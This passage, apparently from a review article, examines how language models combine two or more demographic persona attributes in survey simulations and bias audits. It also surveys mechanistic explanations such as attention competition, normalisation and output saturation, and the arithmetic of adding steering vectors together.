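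The better single error won 78.4% of the contests for GPT-4o-mini, and between 75.3% and 81.2% for the other seven models. To interpret these rates, the researchers constructed artificial pairs from GPT-4o-mini's own single errors and added noise of the size they had observed between repeated runs of the same prompts. When they constructed the pairs by addition, the better single error still won 40.3% of the time. When they gave each pair only the larger of its two single errors, which is dominance, it won 84.3%. On a scale from 0 for addition to 1 for dominance, GPT-4o-mini is at

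(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

When the calculation includes each model's own noise, the eight models score between 0.83 and 0.95. Newer models show the same pattern, with raw rates of 79.1% for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.

With three attributes, the test compares the full sum with the three single errors and the errors for the three pairs. In the seven models with data, the full sum was the best match in only 7.8% to 10.0% of cases. The error for one of the pairs was the best match in 52–66% of cases, and a single error in about a third. In artificial profiles for GPT-4o-mini, the full sum was the best match in 67.2% of cases under addition and 6.6% under dominance. A third attribute therefore changes little, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that the models have an "identity budget" of one to two attributes.

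"Dominance" here covers a range of behaviour, because a model that gave one attribute a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1 would produce much the same results as one that ignored the second attribute. Averaging the two attributes equally cannot explain the results, because that average points in the same direction as their sum.

### An error that all groups share

The budget also appears in the fitted weights. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos fitted e_AB as αe_A + βe_B, the weights typically added up to 0.98, compared with 1.83 for the shifts of real groups. The larger weight typically made up 88% of the total. A total of about 1 would also occur in a model that adds attributes, so it is not strong evidence that the models have room for only one.

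The reason is that much of the model's error has nothing to do with the group. GPT-4o-mini's answers are wrong even for the average American, partly because it assigns 5.1% of people to "Refused", when only 0.7% really refuse. Call this population error e_pop. It is part of e_A, e_B and e_AB alike. If both the real groups and the model add, then

e_AB = e_A + e_B − e_pop

The plain sum e_A + e_B contains the population error twice, while the pair's error contains it once. If the population error is large, the two weights must add up to about 1 to fit the pair's error.

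For example, suppose the population error has length 3 and each attribute adds an error of length 1, with all three at right angles. The pair's error then has length √11, or about 3.3. The population error is 0.9 times as long, which is realistic because Rennard and Xypolopoulos put this ratio between 0.8 and 1.0. Least squares gives each attribute a weight of 10/19, for a total of 1.05, even though the model in this example adds the two attributes' contributions exactly.

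The example gives both attributes the same weight, so it does not reproduce the lopsided weights. But e_A and e_B have a cosine of 0.9 in the example, and when two vectors are that similar, a little noise can move most of the weight from one to the other. Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked for this by looking only at cases with a cosine between −0.3 and 0.3. The weights still added up to 1.02, and the larger one still typically made up 82% of the total.

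That check helps, but it does not rule out addition. Suppose that e_pop is (1, 0), that e_A is (0, 1), and that attribute B adds no error of its own, so e_B is also (1, 0). Then e_A and e_B are at right angles. Addition predicts (0, 1) + (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 1) for the pair, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0, even though the model takes full account of B. Fitting the weights to the models' shifts, which do not contain the population error, would be more informative, but the researchers report such a fit only for people.

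They repeated the contest in two ways that deal with the population error. First, they replaced the sum with the corrected prediction e_A + e_B − e_pop. The better single error now won 73.6% of the contests for GPT-4o-mini, and the eight models scored between 0.80 and 0.95 on the scale from addition to dominance. Second, they ran the same contest on the models' shifts, using the same groups as for real people. The table shows how often the sum won in each version, for GPT-4o-mini and for people.

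| Contest | Sum wins if addition is true | Sum wins if dominance is true | Sum actually wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors, two attributes | 59.7% | 15.7% | 21.6% |
| Same, without double-counting the population error | 64.5% | 16.9% | 26.4% |
| Model's errors, three attributes | 67.2% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Model's shifts, two attributes | 29.7% | not reported | 9.3% |
| Real people's shifts, two attributes | 49.3% | not reported | 44.4% |

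The second and fourth rows are the best evidence that GPT-4o-mini departs from addition, because the population error cannot explain them. The size of the departure is less certain. The researchers simulated addition by summing the measured results for the single attributes, including their noise, so the sum could predict that noise too. A real model would produce new noise for every profile, so the sum would be the best predictor less often. In the wave that the researchers repeated, noise made two runs of GPT-4o-mini with the same prompt differ by 0.119 on average, about as much as a typical single attribute shifts its answers.

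Noise is still unlikely to explain the whole result. In another version of the experiment, the models answered as one person at a time, and the researchers built each distribution from only about ten answers. With that much noise, the better single error would win 54.9% of contests under addition and 79.1% under dominance, and it won about 78%. One attribute therefore probably has much more weight than the other in most cases, but the data do not establish that the weights add up to one.

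### Which attribute survives

If a model mostly keeps one attribute, it should keep the one that matters more for the question. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this by comparing the attribute whose error dominated in each case with the attribute that has the larger real shift. The two matched in 53.3–57.9% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50.4–52.2% expected by chance.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also compared how often an attribute survives with how often it has the larger shift in the survey data. Across five models, race survived 9.5 percentage points less often than the survey data would predict, religion 5.0 points less often, and gender 12.5 points more often. Race survived less often than predicted on all 15 topics, including racial issues. In GPT-4o-mini, Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish identities survived 19–23 points less often than predicted,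 while White identity survived 16 points more often. They conclude that the models discard minority identities in particular.

However, a model that chose between the two attributes at random would produce the same pattern, because it would keep every attribute half the time. If being Black has the larger real shift in 70% of cases, random choice produces a deficit of 20 points. Being white seldom has the larger shift, because white respondents make up most of the population and so their answers are close to the average. If it has the larger shift in 34% of cases, random choice produces a surplus of 16 points. The models' choices are not far from random. The survival rates of the seven attributes mostly stay between 43% and 53%, whichever attribute they are paired with, while the rates in the survey data run from 22% to 78%. The deficits for race and religion therefore mainly reflect the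 models' failure to favour the attributes with the larger real shifts.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also checked whether the model's shift for a pair of attributes more closely resembles its shift for one attribute alone or for the other. This comparison does not use the survey data, so it is better evidence of whether the model gives some attributes more weight. Age was the closer match in 63% of its comparisons, race in 39% and religion in 35%. Party was the closer match in 73% of its comparisons with race and 72% of those with religion, but age, education and income were each a closer match more often than party. By this measure, the model does give race and religion less weight when it combines them with other attributes.

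The deficits were present before the models learned to follow instructions. In the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, which has been through only the first stage of training, the deficit was 10.8 points for race and 5.3 for religion. Later training changed each figure by only 0.6 points, and the experiment could have detected changes of 5.9 points for race and 2.7 for religion. Mistral-7B gave similar results. Training against open racial bias is therefore not the main source of the deficits in these two models, although it could be in the closed models, whose base versions are not public.

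### Asking the model to use both attributes

Changing the prompt did not make two models' answers substantially more additive. Rennard and Xypolopoulos instructed the models to integrate both attributes and, in a separate test, to reason step by step before answering. In GPT-4o-mini, the better single-attribute prediction had a smaller error than the additive prediction in 79.4% of comparisons with the normal prompt, 79.5% with the instruction to integrate and 79.0% with step-by-step reasoning. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 79.7% to 83.1% and 85.5% respectively, so the model moved further from addition.

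Other changes to the prompt made little difference either. Asking the model to simulate individual people, rather than to act as an expert researcher, changed the rates by about two percentage points at most. For some of the open models, reading the probabilities of the answer options directly also changed the rates by no more than that. All combinations of model and method gave rates between 75% and 84%. When the order of the attributes was reversed, the same attribute survived in 76% of cases in Gemma-2-9B and 88% in Claude Haiku 4.5. The choice of attribute is therefore fairly stable, even though it has little to do with which one is more relevant.

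The models can presumably still name the attributes they neglect in other answers. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 the persona of an "18-year-old physically-disabled Jewish blonde African-American queer" and asked for its age, religion, hair colour and so on. The researchers kept only persona instructions that led to a correct answer to every question, and they easily found three.

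### What dominance costs in accuracy

Ignoring an attribute sounds as if it should make the answers much less accurate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this by adding the attributes themselves. For each pair, they took the model's answers for A and for B, subtracted its answers for the average American, and compared the result with the real group:

p̂_A + p̂_B − p̂_pop

GPT-4o-mini's own answers for pairs had an average error of 0.238, meaning about 24% of its simulated respondents would have had to answer differently to match the real ones. The calculated answers were slightly worse, with an error of 0.247. But applying the same formula to the real answers of the single groups gave an error of only 0.062.

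The formula works, so the poor result comes from its inputs. If a model is wrong about Black respondents and about Republicans, correctly combining its answers for the two groups will not make it right about Black Republicans. The 0.062 somewhat understates the error, because the real pairs share respondents with the single groups. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos used one half of the respondents for the prediction and the other for the comparison, the error was 0.106. This is still below 0.134, the average difference between two random halves of the same group.

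Larger models are more accurate but no better at combining attributes. On the same two waves, GPT-5.5's error was 34–38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's, but a single attribute dominated the answer about as often. Rare combinations are no harder for the models than common ones. GPT-4o-mini's error for Republican atheists is 0.277, but about 0.099 of that is noise from the small number of real respondents, and the remaining 0.178 is below the average for typical groups. Earlier audits that found rare combinations especially difficult may have counted this kind of noise as model error.

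### Earlier findings on compound personas

Before this work, researchers mostly compared combinations with their parts without predicting the combined effect by adding the separate effects. Gupta and colleagues gave models personas and tested them on reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, often because it refused to answer, citing the disability. Combinations such as "an Asian Trump supporter" could increase or reduce the bias, depending on the personas.

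In the same experiment, adding an occupation relevant to each subject greatly reduced the drop in scores. For history questions, for example, "a physically disabled person" became "a physically disabled historian". Here the occupation largely overrode the demographic attribute. Telling the model not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect.

An even older experiment, *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues, 2021), used models that could only continue a text. Versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo completed sentences that began with phrases such as "An autistic Muslim man", and a classifier scored how positive the completions were. For 19 (8.8%) of the combinations of gender, religion and disability, the score was significantly lower than for each of the three categories alone. Only "a blind Hindu woman" and "a deaf Hindu woman" also scored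 lower than every pair of their categories. The researchers concluded that the single categories largely predict the bias of the combination.

These scores were sensitive to wording. In the smallest GPT-2 model, "man" had the lowest average score of the four gender terms, but putting "Once upon a time" in front of the prompts gave it the highest. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old. Gupta and colleagues' models answer as the persona, whereas Magee and colleagues' models write about someone else.

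### Why "worse than either alone" is not an interaction

Many audits, including recent ones, use Magee and colleagues' comparison and report an intersectional effect if a combination of attributes fares worse than each attribute alone. *LLM GerryMandering* gives several examples, including *Compounding Disadvantage*, a 2026 audit of the explanations that models write for science students in India and the United States. Two effects that simply add can meet this criterion, as the earlier example of the Muslim woman showed, and *LLM GerryMandering* works out how often they do.

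Suppose a model rates people on several traits, and attributes A and B each move the ratings by a distance L from the average, at an angle θ to each other. If the effects add, the combination lies at a distance of

2L cos(θ/2)

If two attributes each shift the answers a distance L from the average, and the shifts simply add, the combination lies further than L from the average whenever the angle θ between them is below 120 degrees. In a space with many traits, two unrelated shifts are usually near a right angle, so the combination will lie about 1.4 times as far from the average as either attribute alone. Testing whether the combination lies further out than either attribute can also miss real interactions. If two shifts point in nearly opposite directions, they almost cancel, and the combination may lie no further from the average than either attribute alone, even when there is a moderate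 interaction.

A common significance test shuffles the identities among the personas, so that each persona keeps its ratings but gets another's attributes, and checks whether the real data show a larger effect than the shuffled data. Shuffling removes interactions between attributes, but it also removes each attribute's separate effect. A significant result therefore shows that identity matters in some way, but the cause could be two separate effects that add together rather than an interaction.

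The additive null in *LLM GerryMandering* removes only the interactions. It works as follows:

1. A regression predicts each persona's ratings as a constant plus one term for each of its attributes, with no terms for combinations. The part of the ratings that the regression does not explain is the residual.
2. For every pair of values, such as "woman" and "Muslim", the method averages the residuals of all personas that have both. If the two attributes add, this average should be close to zero. Its length measures the interaction.
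3. To see how long the average could be by chance, the method keeps each persona's predicted ratings, multiplies its residual by +1 or −1 at random, and adds the two together. The separate effects survive, but an interaction, which pushes the residuals of a pair in the same direction, cancels out.
4. It repeats this 2,000 times. After adjusting for the number of personas in each pair, it flags a pair only if its interaction exceeds the largest one found anywhere in at least 95% of the artificial datasets.

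The researchers tested both methods on 150 datasets built from models' answers to contain separate effects but no interactions. Of the 738 pairs in each dataset, the usual criterion with shuffling falsely flagged an average of 66.1, and the additive method 0.09. When the researchers planted interactions, the additive method found 84% of them. The usual criterion found 32%, even with the better null.

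The method is less reliable when models can only answer in whole numbers, as on most questionnaires. Rounding makes the answers deviate slightly from an additive pattern even when the underlying effects are additive. The additive method flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets with rounded answers and no planted interactions, compared with a target of 5%.

### Few interactions among people whom models judge

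*LLM GerryMandering* then applied the method to 10,000 descriptions of fictional Indians, each giving a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic position, religion and caste. Thirteen open models and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated every person on 82 questionnaire items, such as whether "this person is the life of the party". In the open models, the additive method flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs, or 3.0%. The usual criterion flagged 52, and only about nine pairs were flagged by both.

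In every model, the largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. For people described as both transgender and queer, all 13 open models gave higher extraversion ratings than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. Such effects are small in practice. The typical model's anxiety score for this group was 0.28 points below the additive prediction on a scale from 0 to 21, and in most models the difference shrank or disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompts. Only about half of all the pairs flagged as interacting were flagged again in a new sample of descriptions.

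Some combinations of caste and class appeared in few descriptions, so the researchers tested them by changing only those two labels in otherwise identical descriptions. Changing a rich Brahmin to a poor working-class Dalit produced a clear interaction in 12 of the 13 models. The low share of flagged pairs is therefore partly due to a lack of data, and a pair that the method does not flag may still interact.

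These results and Rennard and Xypolopoulos's finding that addition usually fails could both be true, even of the same model and task, because the baselines differ. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compare the effect of a pair of attributes with the effect of each attribute when it is the only one in the prompt. In *LLM GerryMandering*, every description contains all six attributes, and the effect of an attribute is its average effect when the other five are also present. The tasks also differ, since one set of models rates a stranger's personality and the other predicts a group's opinions.

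If a model ignores race whenever the prompt also gives an age, the regression on descriptions with both would give race a coefficient of zero, predict the answers exactly, and find no interaction. Yet race does affect the model's answers when it appears alone, so a comparison with single-attribute prompts would reveal the dominance. The regression would also find no interaction in a model that gives every attribute half its normal weight in longer descriptions, while the comparison would reveal the reduced effects. The additive null can detect dominance only if the dominant attribute changes with the particular values, for example if "Dalit" overrides class but "Brahmin" does not. A low rate of interactions in an audit is therefore no evidence that each attribute keeps its full effect.

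### Effects that shrink in company

*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that this kind of audit leaves out. Its personas describe a user to whom the model replies, not a role the model adopts or a person it judges. The researchers combined age, gender and culture into 315 personas, including some with one attribute or none, and paired them with 300 real accounts of emotional experiences. Four models had to identify the user's emotion and write a sympathetic reply.

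For each attribute, such as being 55 or older, Malik and colleagues calculated how much the answers change when the attribute is added to a prompt without a persona, and how much they change on average when it is added to other attributes. If the effects of attributes add up, the two changes should be equal.

In Llama-3-70B, an attribute often had a much smaller effect when it was stated alongside others than when it was stated alone. Replies were scored from 0 to 2 on how far they explored feelings the user had not mentioned. Stating that the user was 55 or older lowered this score by 0.667 when age was the only attribute, but by 0.003 when other attributes were also stated. The average effect of culture on the emotional warmth of the replies fell from 0.252 when stated alone to 0.032 when combined with other attributes.

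For users from Confucian cultures, one effect grew slightly instead of shrinking: the reduction in the anger that the model detected went from 0.035 to 0.041. Malik and colleagues also report effects that changed sign. The effect of "male" on anger went from −0.005 to +0.003, and that of "female" went from +0.007 to −0.006. These reversals are tiny even for scores that mostly lie between 0 and 0.2, and they are weak evidence of a real interaction.

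The larger changes and the shortfall that Yan and colleagues found in film recommendations with implied attributes both suggest sub-additivity. Neither shows whether one attribute dominates the others, because an attribute's average effect would shrink in the same way if all of them lost weight equally. Distinguishing dominance from an equal loss of weight would require separate results for each combination and the weight of each attribute in it.

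## Why attributes can add inside the model and not in its answers

In the conversations that Yan and colleagues used, a weighted sum of the activation contrasts for each cue alone accounts for most of the contrast for two cues together. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's survey experiments, the answers for a persona with two attributes mostly follow one of them. If both results held for the same prompts, an attribute would have to lose its effect somewhere between the activation and the answer. This could happen at several places in a transformer, and each would leave different traces.

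### Lost on the way to the answer

The simplest explanation is that the second attribute is missing from the activation the model answers from. The model has information about party at the token "Republican", which starts out with its own vector. But the model begins its answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about party has to get there.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced this route for personas with one attribute, such as "Asian student". They took multiple-choice questions that a small model answered correctly as one persona and incorrectly as another, and copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying had the largest effects at the first three feed-forward layers and at attention layers 9 to 11. Copying the first feed-forward layer's output at the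 identity word alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every position. Poonia and Jain infer that the early feed-forward layers add meaning to the identity word, and that the middle attention layers then use this meaning to shape the answer.

If a second attribute is lost this way, a race probe trained on single-attribute prompts should fail at the last token of a prompt about a Black Republican. Yan and colleagues found fitted weights of about 0.8 for both cues in Llama, which is evidence against a total loss when cues are implicit. Probes can also recover a stated attribute that the model seldom mentions. In one set of tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, users stated their gender and the probes recovered it in 94–100% of conversations, but the model named it in only 15–47% when asked directly. Chat models may be reluctant to tell users what gender they are. Neither experiment gave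 the model two stated attributes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say that their own results cannot distinguish an attribute that the model never encodes from one that it encodes but gives little weight.

### Competition for attention

An attribute can also reach the last token in a weakened form. Each attention head scores every earlier token, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then collects information from the tokens in proportion to these weights, so if one word gets more weight, the head collects less from the others.

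As an invented example, suppose that in some head "Black" has a score of 2 and "Republican" a score of 4, and that raising e to the scores of all the other tokens gives a total of 10. When the prompt states only race, "Black" gets e²/(e² + 10), or 42% of the attention. When it states only party, "Republican" gets 85%. When it states both, "Black" gets 10% and "Republican" 76%. Dividing each of these shares by the token's share in its single-attribute prompt gives a weight of 0.24 for race and 0.90 for party, for a total of 1.14. If the other tokens got no attention, the total would be exactly 1.

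This is close to the pattern that Rennard and Xypolopoulos call an identity budget, in which the weights sum to about 1 and mostly go to one attribute. Competition for attention would produce both features, so it is the most natural explanation for dominance, but there is little direct evidence for it. Poonia and Jain found five heads in Llama 3.2 1B that attended more to the identity word when it named a race. This attention fell when they replaced the early feed-forward outputs with those from personas such as "good student", so it depends on the word's meaning, not only its position. That agrees with the survey experiments, where the same attribute usually dominated after the order was reversed.

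But each of their personas had only one attribute, so no two identity words were competing. The direction of the effect also doesn't match the survey results, in which race survives less often than most attributes. And a model has many attention heads, so if one attends to the race word and another to the party word, the two words need not compete.

### A shared divisor

Before each attention and feed-forward part, and again before the output step, a transformer rescales the activation. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) gives the formula for layer normalisation, the classic version of this step:

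L(u) = γ ⊙ (u − μ(u)) / σ(u) + β

Here μ(u) and σ(u) are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the activation u, γ and β are constants learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves that after this step a property still has the same direction for every text, but its strength x becomes x/σ(u). Every property is divided by the same σ(u), so if a second attribute makes the activation longer, σ(u) rises and the first attribute's strength after the step falls.

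The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Let the rest of the activation have length B, let each attribute add a vector of length L, and let all three be at right angles. Next to the other attribute, each one keeps

√(B² + L²) / √(B² + 2L²)

of the strength it has alone. If each attribute vector were half as long as everything else together, the loss would be 9%. Realistic vectors are much shorter. In Robbani's measurements in Mistral-7B, the part common to all groups was 95% as long as a typical group's activation. If two attributes share the remainder equally, each loses about 2.5%. The racial difference between applicants' names that Tripathy and Buckmann measured was about 1% as long as the activation, and for two vectors of that size the loss would be less than a hundredth of one per cent. An effect that passes through several layers could lose a little at each, but that is still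 far from losing an attribute.

Normalisation also explains dominance poorly because it shrinks two equally long vectors by the same factor. It could favour one attribute only if the attributes made up most of the activation and one vector were much longer than the other. If the vectors had lengths of 3 and 1 and the activation contained nothing else, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.32.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* also offers some evidence that the rescaling has little effect on how well a probe can read a property. Its probes reconstructed the grammatical links between words with a peak score of 0.7755 before normalisation and 0.7741 after.

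The divisor could still matter for the choice of baseline. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) cites an argument that properties do not interfere through the divisor only if they occupy perpendicular subspaces and their values lie on spheres, so that each property contributes the same length whatever its value. Changing "Black" to "White" would then not affect the divisor, but adding a race to a prompt that mentions none, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos do, would change it.

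### A readout that responds to one attribute

Suppose instead that both attributes reach the last token at full strength. Take two vectors of length 2.5:

v_A = (2, 1.5, 0) and v_B = (0.1, 0, 2.498)

Suppose that the readout depends only on the first number, which it adds to the logit of "Yes". The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which for a yes-or-no question equals the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". The projections of v_A and v_B on the readout are therefore 2 and 0.1. When both attributes are present, the activation is exactly v_A + v_B, so probes can read A from the second number and B from the third without error. But if the probability of "Yes" is 50% with neither attribute, it is 88.1% with A alone, 52.5% with B alone and 89.1% with both. Adding B to A therefore changes the answer by only one percentage point, even though a probe can still detect B.

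*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes a large set of directions in the residual stream of real models that the output step barely converts into token scores. Some neurons write almost entirely to these directions and regulate the model's confidence, with little direct effect on which token it prefers. Demographic information could also lie along these directions.

The mortgage experiment is the closest demographic example. Adding the race vector in the late layers of Gemma-3-12B changed few decisions, even at strengths that reversed nearly all approvals in the middle layers. But when Tripathy and Buckmann took the vector from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, it reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. The late activations therefore contain a racial difference that can affect the decision, but the layers after them hardly respond to it, perhaps because the model has already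 made its decision by then.

Unequal readout weights can explain why one attribute shifts opinions only slightly, but fixed weights cannot explain why an attribute loses its effect when the prompt states another. In the example, B has little effect on the answer even when it is alone, and the logits add perfectly. In the survey results, however, race alone shifts GPT-4o-mini's answers by a non-negligible 0.080 on average, and much of this effect seems to vanish when the prompt states another attribute. The readout could cause this only if it became less sensitive to race when the other attribute was present. Nonlinear layers can produce such an interaction, since a feed-forward layer may respond to race only if party is absent, but small projections alone are not evidence for it.

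### Saturation at the output

The effects of two attributes can add exactly in the logits without adding in the probabilities, because probabilities saturate near 0% and 100%. If a model starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question and each attribute adds 2 to the logit, one attribute alone raises the probability to 88.1%, a gain of 38.1 points. Both together raise it to 98.2%, a gain of 48.2 points, which is 37% less than the 76.2-point sum of the separate gains. This example is not fitted to any study. The 37% is close to the 28–38% shortfall in film recommendations only by coincidence, since that shortfall is based on plot distances, not probabilities.

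Saturation can also make the joint gain larger than the sum of the separate gains. If the model starts at 5% and each attribute adds 1 to the logit, the probability rises to 12.5% with one attribute and to 28.0% with both. The joint gain is 23 points, about 1.5 times the 15-point sum of the separate gains. A shortfall that appeared at every starting probability would therefore need another explanation.

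Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide good evidence that separate influences can add in logits. They pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as "psychopath" in two ways at once. The prompt contained up to 128 questions with answers that fitted the persona, and a steering vector moved the activations in the same direction. In their model, the examples and the vector each contribute a separate term:

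logit of the persona = prior term (changed by steering) + evidence from the examples

The logistic function then turns this sum into a probability, so the same change in the sum moves the probability more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Across five personas, predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths not used in the fitting. But both influences concerned the same persona, so the result gives a reason to hypothesize that race and party also add in logits but does not test this.

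For typical survey answers, saturation is too weak to matter much. If two attributes each raise an answer from 50% to 57%, adding their logits gives 63.7% and adding their percentage-point gains gives 64%, so the joint gain is only 2% smaller than the sum of the separate gains. With shifts of 13 points, the average for party in GPT-4o-mini, it would be 6% smaller. Saturation also reduces the effects of two equally strong attributes by the same amount, so it does not by itself explain why the answer follows one of them.

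### Matching explanations to patterns

The table assumes that each explanation operates alone. "In company" means when the prompt also states another attribute.

| Explanation | Second attribute at the last token | Logits | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | Missing | Follow one attribute | Dominance |
| Competition for attention | Weaker than when alone | Do not add | Dominance, or a loss for both |
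| Normalisation | Slightly weaker than when alone | Fall slightly short of the sum | A small loss for both |
| Unequal but fixed readout | Present | Add | Follow the attribute that has more effect alone |
| Readout that changes in company | Present | Do not add | Dominance |
| Saturation | Present | Add | Less than the sum, or more from a low start |

A shortfall in which both attributes keep some influence, as in the film recommendations, could come from saturation, noise, or the limit of five films per list. Dominance in survey answers requires something that changes an attribute's weight when another attribute is present, so only the explanations in the first, second and fifth rows could account for it.

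The internal and behavioural results do not yet contradict each other, because they describe different situations. Yan and colleagues' models reply to a user who hints at attributes over several sentences without stating them, while in the survey experiments the prompt names a respondent's attributes in a few words. The type of cue matters even for a single attribute. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* signalled race and gender to models through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and its conclusions depended on the cue.

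The tasks differ as well, since one involves choosing films and the other estimating how a group would answer a poll. The two studies overlap only in Mistral-7B and in closely related Llama models with 8 billion parameters (Llama 3 in one, Llama 3.1 in the other), and most of the detailed survey results come from GPT-4o-mini, whose activations are not public. The measures are also hard to compare. The fit of 0.65 inside the model describes thousands of numbers at the layers that Yan and colleagues selected, while the dominance rates come from comparisons between short lists of percentages. Yan and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall in their outputs comes from the part of the activation that the two vectors do not explain, from the readout, or from both.

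### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could separate them by giving an open model four versions of each survey question: one without a persona, one about a Black respondent, one about a Republican and one about a Black Republican. Suppose the answers for the Black Republican follow party rather than race.

The obvious first step is to train a race probe on single-attribute prompts and apply it to the last token of the combined prompt. If the probe fails, race may be missing at that token, or the model may encode it differently when party is present. If the probe succeeds, the result needs careful controls, because attention may merely have copied the word "Black" forward from the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a useful standard in its work on cause and effect. Its probes must recover the right answer, switch when a minimal change to the text reverses that answer, and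 outperform both a sham probe and a random direction. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no answers measures how much information goes unused.

Such gaps can be large. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In 74% of them, a probe on the final layer still identified the right value, so the information had reached the end of the network.

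Patching can show whether a weakened attribute is the cause. In the run on the Black Republican, the researcher would replace only the activation's component along the race direction with its value from the run on the Black respondent. If the component was too weak, the patch would restore it, and the answer should move towards the sum. If it was already at full strength, the patch would change nothing, and the loss must occur later. Copying the whole activation would be a worse test, because it would also remove party.

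Patching one layer may not be enough for this test. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) patched patients' demographics in models that wrote clinical case descriptions. Patching a single layer changed race less than it changed gender, and patching neighbouring layers together worked better. If a patch for race fails at one layer, the readout may still use race.

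To test for competition, the researcher could block the last token's attention to the word "Republican" in the middle layers. Party should lose much of its effect with or without competition, but if race regained the effect it has alone, that would be evidence of competition.

Amplification would then measure how strongly the readout responds to race. The researcher multiplies the race component in the combined prompt until race changes the answer as much as it does when it is the only attribute in the prompt. A factor of 1 would mean that race has its full normal weight in the readout, and a factor of 3 that it has roughly a third of that weight. If no factor works, the readout is insensitive to that direction. Large factors can push the activation outside its normal range, so the experiment needs random vectors of the same length as a control.

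Saturation calls for a different test, which needs only the answer probabilities. With L for the logit of "Yes" in each version of the question, the interaction is

L(Black Republican) − L(Black) − L(Republican) + L(no persona)

In the saturation example, the four values are 4, 2, 2 and 0, so the interaction is zero, even though the two attributes together change the percentage by far less than the sum of their separate effects. For questions with more than two options, the same calculation works with the log of the ratio between each option's probability and that of a reference option.

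Rennard and Xypolopoulos already have suitable probabilities for their open models, but they tested for addition in the percentages. They argue that this choice makes no difference when shifts are small. That is reasonable for real groups, whose average shifts are 0.04 to 0.09, but less safe for a model that can shift a group by 0.55 on a single question. The newest models in their study cannot be used to check this, because GPT-5.5 rejects requests for token probabilities and Anthropic's interface does not provide them.

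## What happens when steering vectors are added together

When a prompt describes a Black Republican, the model has to combine the two attributes. With steering, the researcher combines them by adding two vectors to the activation at once:

h′ = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

Researchers have tested whether adding two vectors at strengths a₁ and a₂ changes the model's behaviour by the sum of their separate effects at those strengths. Most of these tests used personality traits and writing styles, such as nervousness or brevity. The problems researchers met could also arise with demographic vectors, though some of their solutions would suit these vectors badly.

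### Three ways for a sum to go wrong

When two steering vectors are added, the longer one can dominate the sum. Suppose v₁ has length 10, v₂ has length 3, the two are at right angles, and both strengths are 1. The sum has length √109, or about 10.4, and lies 17 degrees from v₁ but 73 degrees from v₂, so it points mostly along v₁. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) found that the vectors for several personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at layer 7 and 1.4 at layer 14. The trait with the longest vector also differed between layers.

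Scaling both vectors to length one removes this problem but doesn't change the angle between them. If the cosine of that angle is c, adding both vectors moves the activation by 1 + c along each. At layer 14 of the same model, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, and those for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of 0.46. The table shows the effect for vectors of length one.

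| Pair | Cosine | Movement along each vector at strength 1 | Strength that gives a movement of 1 | Length of the total push at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Any perpendicular pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.17 |

When steering vectors are added together, opposed vectors partly cancel, and similar ones amplify what they share too much. A researcher can correct for both by changing the vectors' strengths, but the combined vector must then be 63% longer for the opposed pair than for the similar pair, which makes incoherent text more likely.

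When two steering vectors differ in length, the angle between them has a larger effect on movement along the shorter one. If v₁ has length 10, v₂ has length 3, and their cosine is −0.45, the sum moves the activation along v₂ by 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which is away from the second attribute even though the researcher added its vector. With a cosine of 0.46, the sum moves the activation by 3 + 4.6 = 7.6, about two and a half times as far as v₂ alone would.

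These figures describe only the activation at the point of injection, not how later layers read it.

### Nervous, inventive and slightly careless

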